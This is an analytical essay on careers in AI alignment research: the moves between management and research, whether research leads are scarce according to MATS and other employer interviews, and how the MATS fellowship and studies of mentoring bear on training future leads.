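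The hiring decision makes sense in either case if the leaders' direction is good. It is riskier if the direction is wrong, because the organization has selected people who are less likely to object. Nanda's team, for instance, needed people who were prepared to say that its work on sparse autoencoders was not producing good enough results. A strong research record may not be enough for a researcher to win a management post at a growing organization. Learning to carry out a decision they argued against could help them as much as another paper.

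### Trying management for three months

A researcher can try research management without giving up research. In May 2026, someone who had just managed six research groups on a part-time fellowship, and had since returned to research on another fellowship, argued that technical researchers without a permanent job should consider a three-month contract as a research manager. The manager would look after five groups, each with a mentor and three or four junior researchers. A fellow would see one group in the same three months, and would need more than a year to take part in five projects.

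The argument is that much of what makes a group succeed is hard to learn except by watching it happen. A manager sees how several mentors choose problems and divide the work, notices which mistakes keep coming up, and gets to know up to 20 researchers. A contract manager also practices setting priorities, dividing work and keeping up morale, which a lead needs to do.

The same person acknowledges the drawbacks. The manager's own research stops for three months, projects can lose momentum, and other people's difficulties can be emotionally tiring. The advice is mainly for people who already have a first-author paper at a good conference. The comparison deliberately leaves out most of the case for spending the time on research, because its aim was to point out advantages of managing that people overlook.

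A manager on this contract probably learns more about running a project and developing people than about research taste, because the manager watches five mentors choose problems without choosing one. Privately predicting in the first week which of the five projects will succeed, and checking the predictions at the end, would give the manager some useful practice. But three months is often too short to show whether a project was worth doing, and the manager never has to defend the choice or live with its consequences.

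The person who made this case is one of the few public examples of someone in alignment moving from management back to research, and was already considering returning to management permanently. Conmy's move to a research engineer role may look like another example, but the title doesn't show whether he has stopped leading research, and he still supervises fellows.

### Engineers and the technical ladder

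Companies in other industries have long tried to reward technical people without making them managers. The usual method is a dual ladder, which has one series of promotions for managers and another for technical staff, with equal status and pay in principle. By 1990 such ladders were more than forty years old and had a poor reputation.

Allen and Katz (1985), in *The dual ladder*, asked engineers and scientists at nine large American organizations to rate three career options from 1 to 7: moving up the managerial ladder, moving up the technical ladder, and working on the projects that interested them most, whether or not it brought promotion. According to Delay's blog post *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), 45.8 percent rated interesting projects highest, 32.6 percent management and 21.6 percent the technical ladder. (Delay puts the sample at 2,157 managers and engineers, while the abstract of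 the 1986 journal version mentions nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists.) Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give similar percentages for ten organizations.

Older engineers were more likely to prefer interesting projects. A single survey can't show whether engineers' preferences change with age or whether the older ones had always preferred such projects. *The treble ladder revisited* (Allen and Katz, 1991) therefore followed up with 84 of the same people after nine years. Their preferences had moved in the direction the first survey predicted, so aging is the more likely explanation.

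The finding doesn't transfer neatly to alignment. The survey measured what people wanted, not how well they worked under each system, and was done about forty years ago. A commenter on Delay's post objected that everybody wants an interesting project, including managers. In alignment, choosing the project is a large part of a lead's job, so a researcher who ticks the third option might want to become a research lead to make that choice, or might want to avoid leading because it means spending the week on other people's projects. Still, the survey gives labs a reason to doubt that a more senior title will satisfy a researcher whose work stays the same.

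The technical ladder's bigger problem was often that it gave engineers little power. Katz, Tushman and Allen (1990), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders*, explain that a promoted manager usually gets more staff and influence, while a promoted engineer gets more freedom but often less influence over what the organization does. Companies then start using the technical ladder to reward loyalty or to console people they passed over for management. Once that happens, engineers see a technical promotion as a sign that they weren't good enough to manage.

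On paper, Anthropic's pairing avoids part of this problem because a research lead without reports can still direct a team. A senior contributor who only gets more freedom to pursue their own ideas is in a weaker position, much like the engineers on the old technical ladders. A researcher comparing offers could ask for a recent example of a senior contributor changing what the rest of the team worked on.

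Katz and colleagues also followed 345 technical staff at one large research and development facility. They recorded who talked to whom about work on one random day a week for 15 weeks, then checked five years later who had been promoted. Supervisors seemed to make a large difference. Of the 24 engineers whose supervisor had moved up the technical ladder, 10 had done the same, compared with less than 10 percent of engineers with any other kind of supervisor. Promotion to management was most common among people who had worked for a "gatekeeper," a supervisor with unusually many contacts inside the department and outside the company. Seven of the 17 engineers who had worked for a gatekeeper became managers, compared with seven of the 46 who had worked for other supervisors.

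The supervisors may have shaped their engineers' careers, or ambitious engineers may have ended up with well-connected supervisors. The comparisons cover small groups within limited age ranges, and almost 37 percent of the original staff had left. Katz and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other organizations. It is similarly unclear how much Nanda influenced the former fellows who went on to lead.

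Among the 18 people in the study who had climbed the technical ladder, those who had talked more with other parts of the business, such as marketing and manufacturing, were making better technical contributions five years later. The correlation was 0.66, though with so few people the true figure could be much weaker. The result fits Nanda's experience of advising a company. A senior alignment researcher who knows the people who run the production systems may also find it easier to do work that the company uses.

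### Promoting the best performers

Organizations often reward their best contributors by putting them in charge of other people. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested how well this works for salespeople. They used sales records for 38,843 workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, during which 1,553 of the workers became managers. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms promote people who are good at their current job over those who would make the best managers.

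A salesperson who sold twice as much as a comparable colleague was 32 percent more likely to become a manager in a given month. To see how good the new managers were, Benson and colleagues compared how much the same salesperson sold under different managers, so that nobody got credit for inheriting a strong team. When a new manager had sold twice as much before promotion, each subordinate's sales were 6.1 percent lower. A typical manager had five subordinates, so the team lost almost a third of one person's sales. The data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a loss of about 12 percent per subordinate.

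This comparison could mislead, because firms might promote a mediocre salesperson only if they showed exceptional promise as a manager. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who got promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. Even among these borderline cases, stronger salespeople made worse managers. The firms were accepting less managerial potential from their top sellers than from everyone else. Benson and colleagues estimate that managers would have been 30 percent better, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales, if firms had chosen them purely for managerial potential.

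The firms may still have had good reason to promote their best salespeople. The chance of promotion motivates people to sell, and a firm that passed over its best performers might lose some of that effort. Firms also gave sales less weight when choosing managers for large teams, where a poor manager does more damage.

Salespeople who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but firms didn't consistently promote them. Benson and colleagues suggest this may be because people could easily add colleagues to a sale if they knew it would help their careers. Researchers could add co-authors to papers in the same way, so a lab that promoted people for having many co-authors would soon see longer author lists. It would learn more by asking those co-authors what the candidate had done for them.

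Benson and colleagues studied only sales, though they mention that the same problem could arise in science and engineering. Their warning probably applies best to people management, since coaching someone or handling a conflict takes different skills from running experiments. It applies less well to choosing research, because a lead who reviews an experiment uses much of the same judgment as the contributor who designed it. A strong technical record should therefore count for more than a strong sales record does. But research is much harder to measure than sales, and a contributor's record may partly reflect a mentor who chose good problems, which makes it an even less certain guide to how that person will lead.

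An alignment lab couldn't repeat the study on its own staff, because it has too few leads and no equivalent of monthly sales, but it can let people supervise before it promotes them. Google DeepMind's safety team encourages its members to advise outside researchers, often on projects that don't need a lab's resources. After a few months, those outside researchers could say whether their adviser helped them choose a better problem and whether they now need less help. Their feedback wouldn't show how the adviser would handle an employee whose work had been poor for a year, because outside advisers don't have to write performance reviews.

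## Are research leads scarce? What MATS and others found, 2023 to 2026

People who advise new alignment researchers often say that the field has plenty of contributors and too few research leads. If they are right, a good contributor who learns to lead becomes much more useful, and programs that train leads have a strong case for funding. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued this in 2023, and MATS has since interviewed employers about it twice. Nobody has counted the field's leads or lead vacancies. Nearly all the evidence consists of statements by employers and trainers about what they need, and most of it comes through MATS.

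### The case Kidd made in 2023

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the field should pursue more research directions at once, and that the main obstacle was a lack of high-quality research leads. Very capable AI might arrive before the existing teams have worked through their plans one at a time. If those plans share an assumption that turns out to be wrong, they could all fail. Kidd thought that existing organizations should stay small, because an organization that outgrows its ability to manage research dilutes its vision. The field would therefore have to grow by adding teams, each of which would need a lead.

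He called contributors a "serial bottleneck" and leads a "parallel bottleneck." He didn't explain these terms in the memo, which is a list of discussion points, but the invented monitoring project illustrates what he probably meant. A third contributor might have finished the experiments sooner, while a second lead could have started on one of the two ideas the first lead put aside, although that lead would have needed contributors too.

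Kidd also thought contributors were easier to train or hire. Bootcamps such as ARENA, which teach machine learning engineering, need tutors who know machine learning, and there are plenty of those. Organizers can therefore copy a bootcamp in a new city without taking up experienced alignment researchers' time. Contributors don't have to share an organization's aims as closely as leads do, so employers can recruit from a larger pool. Engineers also cost less than scientists, and a good lead attracts outside funding.

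But a lead needs their own view of how AI could cause harm and how research might prevent it. Kidd gave several reasons. Alignment researchers have little to check their choices against. Much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more dangerous, so somebody has to weigh the tradeoff. And a new kind of AI system can make a research agenda out of date, and then the lead has to find a new one.

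Those are good reasons to think that leads are important, but they don't show that leads are scarce. As evidence of scarcity, Kidd cited what had happened at particular organizations. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. Anthropic was hiring a lot, but its safety teams were still small. People had founded few alignment organizations despite enormous interest in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older nonprofit that had long since stopped hiring, took on five more people immediately after one researcher joined.

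The last example is the most persuasive, because the jobs appeared once there was somebody to lead. It also suggests that the five contributors had been available all along. But it is a single case, and the other examples could have other explanations. For instance, Anthropic may have kept its safety teams small by choice, and a shortage of research managers is not necessarily a shortage of people who can choose research questions.

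### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS held its 31 interviews in 2024 partly to check this claim, and found it somewhat true, mostly for mid-sized organizations that needed more leadership capacity. Even at those organizations, people skills often mattered more than original ideas about strategy. Most smaller organizations had formed around a founder's vision or found senior advisers early, so they already had plenty of ideas to work on.

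MATS sorted researchers into three types. A connector links theory to experiments and opens up new lines of research. One of MATS's examples is Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control at Redwood. An iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers are managers and communicators who also know enough to be useful as researchers. The table shows which types each kind of organization wanted most.

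| Type of organization | What it wanted, in order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the large AI companies | Iterators, then amplifiers | They had a long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplied the ideas |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then iterators | They had more people and projects to manage |
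| Independent research, according to its funders | Iterators, then connectors | Funders preferred work on a few established directions |

University researchers also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more highly than the companies or small nonprofits did.

The three types in the table don't correspond to contributors and leads, so the table doesn't show that employers wanted contributors and had enough leads. MATS counted Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Ethan Perez as iterators, and all three direct other people's research. In a January 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described iterators as active researchers with strong research taste who rarely create new paradigms. He also told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that he doesn't think of research leads as amplifiers. An employer who asks for an experienced iterator,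 someone who can plan and run a whole series of experiments, may want much of what a lead does.

The ranking is also a poor measure of how much each person is worth. One of the 2024 report's authors recalled that many interviewees wanted about fifty more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two connectors, which easily puts iterators first by number. But the same author estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 additional hires, and is responsible for about half of what the team produces if the organization couldn't otherwise have hired them. By that estimate, the ten managers deserve as much credit as the fifty iterators. So Anthropic's interpretability team could call managers its most important vacancy in 2024 without contradicting the first row of the table.

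MATS found different problems in the supply of each type. Good managers are common in other industries, but too few were moving into AI safety or rising from technical posts to meet the demand. An iterator from another field may need six months or more of extra training. Connectors take the longest to develop. People get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing it for years and arguing with experienced researchers, who have little time to spare.

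Yet many people applied to MATS and similar programs as aspiring connectors, and few employers wanted them. One interviewee said a new person's ideas would have to be really good, because the field already had many people whose ideas weren't. So the field could be short of good agenda-setters and still have a surplus of people who wanted to set agendas.

### A shortage of supervisors

In the 23 interviews that MATS Research conducted in late 2025, a major complaint was that technical organizations had too few senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops. An organization with money to hire may therefore turn down a promising junior and wait for someone who can set an agenda and work with little help.

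Organizations hold out for independent researchers because each lead can supervise more of them. Suppose a lead can spend ten hours a week on supervision. That is enough for four juniors who each need two and a half hours, or ten independent researchers who each need one.

A bad hire also does more harm when supervision is scarce, because that person takes up supervision time somebody else needed. The employers interviewed therefore gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They learned more from these than from credentials, job interviews or even publications.

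Kidd described the same problem to Cognitive Revolution. He said that once an organization is growing quickly, the main constraint is whether a new person is worth the extra management and can take some of it on. He added that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling.

A team growing that fast soon needs more managers. Suppose a team of 20 has two managers with nine reports each. If it triples in a year and keeps the same ratio, it will need six managers. If the four new managers all come from the original 18 contributors, more than one in five of those contributors will have to become a manager that year. Such a team has good reason to prefer candidates who could soon lead.

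Some large organizations, however, told MATS Research that they clearly had the capacity to take on more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study," and doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees described each problem.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, heard something similar from more than ten hiring managers. They struggled most to find people who cared deeply about the risks from AI and could "own and lead work independently." BlueDot used these conversations to write a profile of a research lead as someone who can take a study from the initial question to publication, asks questions that open up useful directions, has a strong professional network, and is a recognized expert with the publications to prove it.

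Few people in any field would match that description, and BlueDot says the profile is only illustrative. The employers had fewer than 50 staff each and couldn't match the salaries at big technology companies, so pay may explain part of their difficulty. They also wanted experienced people to lead engineering, policy and communications, which looks more like a general shortage of senior staff than a shortage of research leads.

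*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews everything its author could find on the subject in late April 2026, from roughly the previous three years. It concludes that the field has strong programs for young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them, and that research managers are particularly hard to find. The review found anecdotes but no systematic data on leaders and founders. Its author suspects that leaders are scarce, but says there is no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

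The author had been around AI safety for only four months and asked more experienced people to check the work. The review is most useful for showing what nobody has measured. For example, it found no reliable estimate of how many people worked full-time on AI safety in 2026.

### How many supervisors would the new fellows need?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Suppose that organizations hired all of them, and that each supervisor made room for 5 to 10 people, as the 2024 report's author estimated. The lowest and highest numbers of supervisors would be:

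2,000 / 10 = 200

2,500 / 5 = 500

That is a lot of experienced people for a young field to find in one year. But the calculation only illustrates how quickly the need for supervision could grow, and is not a forecast.

Organizations won't hire every fellow. Some fellows will return to a degree or an existing job, others will leave the field, and anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may appear in the total twice. A few fellows are experienced enough to supervise others. Current supervisors may also have room for more people, but nobody can say how much without a count of the field's staff.

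The number of people per supervisor is even less certain. The estimate of 5 to 10 comes from one person's reply in an online discussion. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 reports and that one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18. With 18 people per supervisor, the same fellows would need only 111 to 139 supervisors. But Kidd was describing how stretched these teams were, so his examples don't show that the arrangement works well. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week would take almost half of a 40-hour week.

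The calculation also treats research managers and research leads as interchangeable. If most of the fellows join projects with a clear direction, the field could meet much of the need by hiring managers from other industries. But if each small group starts its own project, the field will need far more people with research taste.

### What "scarce" can mean

People who say research leads are scarce may mean that too few people can lead, that too few posts exist for those who can, that existing leads have too little time to supervise, or that employers set a very high bar. These problems need different remedies, and some remedies for one would make another worse.

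If too few people are able to lead, good posts should stay empty even when the pay and requirements are reasonable. Training would help, although it might take years. The evidence for this is thin. The shortage could also be hard to see. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that when an organization can't find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. Outsiders would then see no vacancy. For example, when Nanda took over his team, outsiders couldn't tell how many better-prepared candidates there were.

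A shortage of executives is different from a shortage of research leads. 80,000 Hours reported in January 2026, after talking to Kidd, that the field lacked executives and that someone who had managed and grown a team of more than 30 could be very useful even without much direct experience of AI. Such a person could run an organization well without being able to tell a promising alignment experiment from a pointless one.

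If posts were scarce instead, able people would apply for jobs and find that no organization wanted a second research agenda. MATS heard roughly this about connectors in 2024, and Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that organizations rarely hire them. He said the good ones are already well known and often run their own organizations. Training more agenda-setters would only increase competition for the few posts, unless funders also paid for new teams.

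The interviews from late 2025 are the most direct evidence of a shortage of supervision time. An organization can free up its leads' time by giving some of their other work to people managers or research managers. This could help within months, while training a new lead from scratch could take years.

There is also good evidence that the bar is high. According to Kidd, hiring managers say they have the money and a clear need, but candidates don't meet their standard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and that many take fewer people than they have room for. If a lack of supervisors were the only limit, those programs would fill their places.

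Employers probably reject some people who could do the work. Even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and reviewers who face thousands of applications can't spend long on each. If an employer concludes that able people are rare, that may be partly because its selection process misses them. Several employers told MATS Research that they wanted to observe candidates for longer in realistic conditions, while others preferred four-week trials that would let them screen four to five times as many people.

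These problems can also cause one another. When leads have little time to supervise, employers hire more selectively, so fewer juniors get a first job in which they could learn to lead. A few years later, fewer people are able to supervise the next group.

### Doubts about the interviews

All the interview studies asked people who they wanted to hire, not what would make AI safer. If a hundred people already work on interpretability, one more may add little even if a team is eager to hire them. One of the 2024 report's authors replied to this objection that the field has a huge backlog of experiments, and that each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. That answer is reasonable if the experiments are worth doing, but it relies on the judgment of the people who chose the agendas, and an employer with a bad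 agenda would also report a backlog.

Founders also have little reason to ask for someone who would take the organization in another direction. A reader of the 2024 report compared asking organizations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most companies want exactly one, even though chief executives are important. MATS Research accepts part of this objection. It reported in late 2025 that employers still strongly preferred iterators, but an extra agenda-setter might be worth more to the field than an extra person working on an existing agenda.

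The low demand for connectors therefore doesn't show whether the field has enough of them. Most of the organizations in the 2024 interviews would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of ideas. They didn't want an untested person with an agenda, which is understandable because a single research direction can take a year to test.

These studies are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Kidd wrote the 2023 memo, scoped and edited the 2024 report, and gave direction and editorial help on the next one. He was the source for the 80,000 Hours article and gave feedback on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which warns that most of its sections depend heavily on him and MATS. MATS trains researchers and raises money to do so, so it has an interest in finding that the field needs more of them. BlueDot's interviews are more independent,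 but BlueDot also trains people for the field and recommends its own course in the article that reports them.

In MATS's favor, its 2024 report weakened the claim Kidd had made a year earlier. MATS then decided to give more weight to iterators when selecting fellows, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to promote the training of leads. It also has unusually good access to employers. But MATS still has an interest in the findings, because it trains both iterators and future leads and would benefit from almost any evidence of unmet demand.

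### Why MATS turns mentors away

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27 percent of applicants for its winter 2026 program. This seems to count against the claim that people who can direct research are scarce, since a program that depends on them should accept nearly every one it can get.

Kidd told Haimes that about 275 people applied to be mentors in a summer round and that MATS rejected roughly 80 percent of them, or 220. Thirty advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted about the top 10 percent automatically and rejected about the bottom 40 percent, or 110 people. For the middle half, it also considered how to cover a wide range of research agendas. It must have rejected about 110 people from this group, which fits Kidd's statement that "at least a hundred, maybe 150" of the mentors MATS turns away are good enough.

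If each of those 110 people could supervise two fellows, together they could take 220. This part of the field had more good mentors than places for them. Yet in the same interview Kidd said, "we still think mentorship is the main bottleneck in AI safety."

Both statements could be true, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than leading an employee. A mentor can give a few hours a week for three months while the program finds the fellow, pays them and helps them plan. An employer needs somebody to direct a new researcher for years, including when a project fails and there is no obvious next one. Many people who can mentor a fellow may lack the time or skill to lead an employee. Some of the rejected mentors also supervise people elsewhere, since Kidd passes their names to other programs.

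Still, MATS turns away many good mentors, so probably more than a handful of people in the field can direct a research project. Organizations may be able to find some of their future leads among people who already supervise fellows well, and give them the time and money to run a team.

### Enough ideas at Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah's account of his own team challenges the claim most directly. In the December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah said he wanted people who would get obvious ideas into use, because "we have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do." He said the difficulty was implementing them, which required more software engineering relative to machine learning research.

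The reason is that a model like Gemini is hard to change. Google has to produce one set of model weights that follows instructions, speaks many languages, runs quickly, behaves safely and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something unrelated. Somebody has to find and fix the damage, so the team can make only a few safety changes at a time. Another lead with new ideas would add to a list of proposed changes that is already too long.

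A shortage of implementers at one company doesn't rule out a shortage of leads elsewhere, such as at a nonprofit that has lost its only lead. Shah was describing a team that had established leaders and was hiring considerably less than Anthropic or OpenAI. The interviewees in late 2025 also distinguished between research and production work at the large AI companies, and said the companies fill production jobs mostly from their own engineers, who already know the systems. Fellowships that produce good researchers may do little to fill those production jobs.

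The work Shah describes also takes more judgment than the word "implementation" suggests. If a team can make only a few changes to Gemini at a time, somebody has to decide which are worth the effort, and a poor choice can keep a better safety measure out of the model for months.

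## Training people to lead: the MATS fellowship and the PhD

In the 2023 memo where he called research leads the field's main bottleneck, Kidd also argued that people could become leads faster by working under an experienced researcher alongside other newcomers. MATS offers this arrangement for a few months, and a PhD offers a looser version for several years. Most of the evidence about MATS comes from MATS itself, and the large studies of research mentoring cover other sciences and report only correlations.

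### How the fellowship works

The summer 2026 program was the largest so far, according to MATS, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It lasted 12 weeks. The autumn program, which ended on December 4, was about two weeks shorter, and the one that starts in January 2027 is 12 weeks again. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the January stipend is $19,200, plus housing, and applicants don't need any experience in AI safety.

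MATS selects people in three stages. Applicants first send written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experimental research may then have to take tests of coding and research taste. Everyone who gets through applies to "streams," each of which has one or more mentors and a shared research agenda. The mentors often interview people or set them a trial task, then rank the ones they want. Applicants rank the streams too, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce one offer per person.

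About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 (roughly 5 percent) got offers. In summer 2022, MATS accepted a third of applicants. The 2026 figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's own data. It appears to be largely machine-written, and its summaries sometimes contradict its tables, so the tables are safer to rely on.

An AI model did much of the early sorting that summer, screening out applicants who clearly fell short and scoring the rest. About 600 went on to the mentors. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* explains that, for experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35 percent for technical execution and 15 percent for soft skills. The research score was reduced, to as little as 60 percent of its value, if an applicant's experience was far from the streams they wanted. On a ten-point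 scale, a researcher from a distant field who scored 8 could therefore get 4.8, which takes 1.6 points off the total, while perfect soft skills could add only 1.5. Soft skills made little difference to who reached the mentors, although a lead needs them to develop other people.

Fellows have some say over what they study. *Applying to MATS* describes most projects as independent, with the fellow and mentor scoping them together in the early weeks. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. But the mentor has already set the stream's agenda, so fellows practice choosing a question within it. The extension after the fellowship gives them more responsibility for their own progress. MATS expected about 75 percent of the summer fellows to continue into it.

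### Learning a mentor's judgment without deferring to it

Kidd thinks mentors help because their feedback is quick. A researcher working alone may take months to discover that a project was a poor choice, while a mentor who has made the same mistake can point it out in the first meeting. Mentors also know a lot that they have never written down. Kidd calls learning this "downloading" the mentor's model, meaning their way of judging which problems matter and what might solve them.

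His advice to fellows is "Download, but don't defer." His example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that AI systems will seize power. Carlsmith divides the argument into steps, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. A newcomer can learn the argument by changing the numbers and seeing how the result changes, or can object to the choice of steps. Both are more useful than memorizing Carlsmith's answer.

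Some fellows have criticized their mentors' agendas in ways Kidd found useful. These agendas included shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI many motives that become active in different situations, and natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to form the same concepts.

This could work with an experimental agenda, such as the invented monitoring project. A fellow under that lead could learn to ask of every idea whether somebody else will find the answer anyway. The fellow could then ask the same question about the lead's own choice, and point out that a company paying for a monitor would probably notice by itself that long records cause trouble.

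Kidd also wants fellows to learn from one another. In one exercise, a "builder" proposes a plan for making AI safe and a "breaker" looks for ways it would fail. He suggests teaming up a theorist, an experimenter and someone good at explaining results.

Quick feedback from a mentor is only one person's opinion. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, a second experienced researcher often held the opposite view. A fellow who learns to predict one mentor's verdicts may learn little beyond that mentor's preferences, so the criticism matters as much as learning to predict the verdicts.

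The program also gives fellows a reason to defer to their mentors, since they need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get an extension. Plenty of mentors would gladly endorse a fellow who disagrees with them, but a fellow who has known their mentor for two months can't be sure of that.

### What studies of mentoring found

Research on other sciences supports parts of Kidd's theory. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses data on nearly 40,000 scientists and more than 1.1 million papers to compare people whose mentors later won a prize with matched scientists whose mentors did not. The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to do exceptionally well. Uzzi told Chemistry World that this meant winning a prize, joining the US National Academy of Sciences or being in the most cited quarter of their field. Because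 the mentors won their prizes later, fame from the prize can't have drawn good students to them.

The most successful students studied original topics rather than their mentors' and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that students have to use their mentor's unwritten knowledge to break new ground, which is close to what Kidd advises.

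A later study suggests that students can move too far from their mentor's topics. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped papers that are often cited together into topics, then measured the share of each student's topics on which the mentor had never published.

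Students who moved a moderate distance from their mentors had the most influence, as measured by citations. Those who stayed very close had less, and so did those who moved very far. The most cited scientists often started in an area that was a sideline for their mentor, then built up their own topics. Writing too many papers with the mentor went with lower impact, while working with the mentor's other collaborators went with higher impact. (Yifang Ma worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.)

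Computer science is closer to most alignment work. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) found that some people stopped publishing with their adviser almost as soon as they graduated, some tapered off over about five years, and some carried on for at least ten. The group that stopped soonest had the most citations throughout their careers, and the group that carried on longest had the shortest careers.

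None of this shows that breaking away from a mentor causes a student to do better. People with strong ideas of their own probably break away sooner, and they would probably have done well anyway. Xing and colleagues also included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so a student who chose a very different topic, failed and left science would not be in the data. Independence may therefore be riskier than it looks.

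Two other studies suggest that having more than one mentor helps. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) covers 18,856 biomedical researchers who trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success than the graduate mentor, and people who combined ideas from both did better.

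*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) comes closest to measuring who becomes a lead. It counts how many PhD students each of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry went on to supervise. Those who had several supervisors went on to supervise more students than those who had one. When the supervisors had very different expertise, more people supervised many students, but more also supervised none. Because alignment researchers disagree so much about which projects are good, a fellow has a particular reason to find a second mentor, perhaps by joining a different team after the fellowship.

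### Where the alumni go

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that, by MATS's own count, 80 percent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10 percent founded an AI safety organization. MATS now states on its recruiting page that 75 percent of alumni from before 2026 work in the field. That isn't necessarily a decline, because the newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job.

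An earlier survey shows how much such numbers can depend on who answers. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), by the pseudonymous utilistrutil, 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment. But only 72 of the roughly 157 people who had been through the first four programs replied (46 percent). The true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did. It is probably closer to the top of this range, but people with good news are more likely to fill in a survey.

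"Working on AI safety" also covers very different situations. MATS followed up with the 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension in 2024. By that December, 33 percent were doing independent research, 22 percent were doing a PhD, 6 percent worked at technical safety organizations and 17 percent had not found a job. An independent researcher may be choosing excellent problems or may be between jobs.

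There is no public count of how many alumni have become research leads or mentors. Arthur Conmy and Joseph Bloom have, but two well-known people out of hundreds tell us little about the rate. The closest available statistic is the 10 percent of alumni who founded organizations. It is a poor substitute because a founder may never direct a research project, and people can lead research without founding an organization.

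Alumni's answers about how MATS helped them don't settle the question either. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the 2026 analysis, reports a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). The written summary lists skills behind connections, but its own table shows the reverse. Skill could include better judgment about what to study, but the survey didn't separate that from better coding.

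MATS may train its mentors to lead as much as it trains its fellows, because mentors practice choosing projects for other people and helping them improve. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors reported getting 18 percent better at mentoring on average, and mentoring experience was one of the benefits they mentioned most. The 18 percent figure is rough. Nanda also had this kind of practice before he took over his team.

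A better test of the fellowship would compare people who got in with similar people who didn't. Athey (2026) did this for a program that mentored women in Poland who wanted to move into technology jobs. The program had more applicants than places, so it selected participants at random. After a year, mentoring had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points. The mentoring mostly helped participants build a professional network, so the result doesn't show whether mentoring improves research taste. But MATS, which had about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, could use the same method. If it drew lots among applicants close to the cutoff and checked five years later how many in each group were leading projects, it would have the first real estimate of the fellowship's effect.

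### Why employers want more than three months

Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to spot an independent researcher. They had a good point, because good supervision makes it hard to tell who is independent. Suppose two fellows each make one important decision a week for 12 weeks. Left alone, the first would get 80 percent of them right and the second only 50 percent. If their mentor catches three quarters of the mistakes in time, the first will on average end up with 95 percent right and the second with about 88 percent.

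| | Wrong decisions without a mentor | Wrong decisions the mentor misses |
|---|---|---|
| First fellow | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Second fellow | 6 | 1.5 |

On average, the finished projects differ by about one bad decision, which an employer reading the papers could easily put down to luck. If both fellows then took jobs where nobody checked their plans, the second would make more than twice as many mistakes. (The numbers are invented.)

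Some employers wanted to watch candidates for longer, and the extension already allows this for most fellows. Someone who stays a year will probably have to choose a second project, and the mentor can step back and see how the fellow manages. An employer who wants to know how independently a fellow works could ask about those later months, or about any time the mentor was away.

Employers also suggested that mentors write a structured assessment of each fellow. The mentor in the example knows that one fellow needed correcting about four or five times and the other about twice. Ordinary references rarely include such details because, as one interviewee told MATS, "every professor says their students are brilliant." The assessment would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence, and would come from a researcher whose standards the employer knows.

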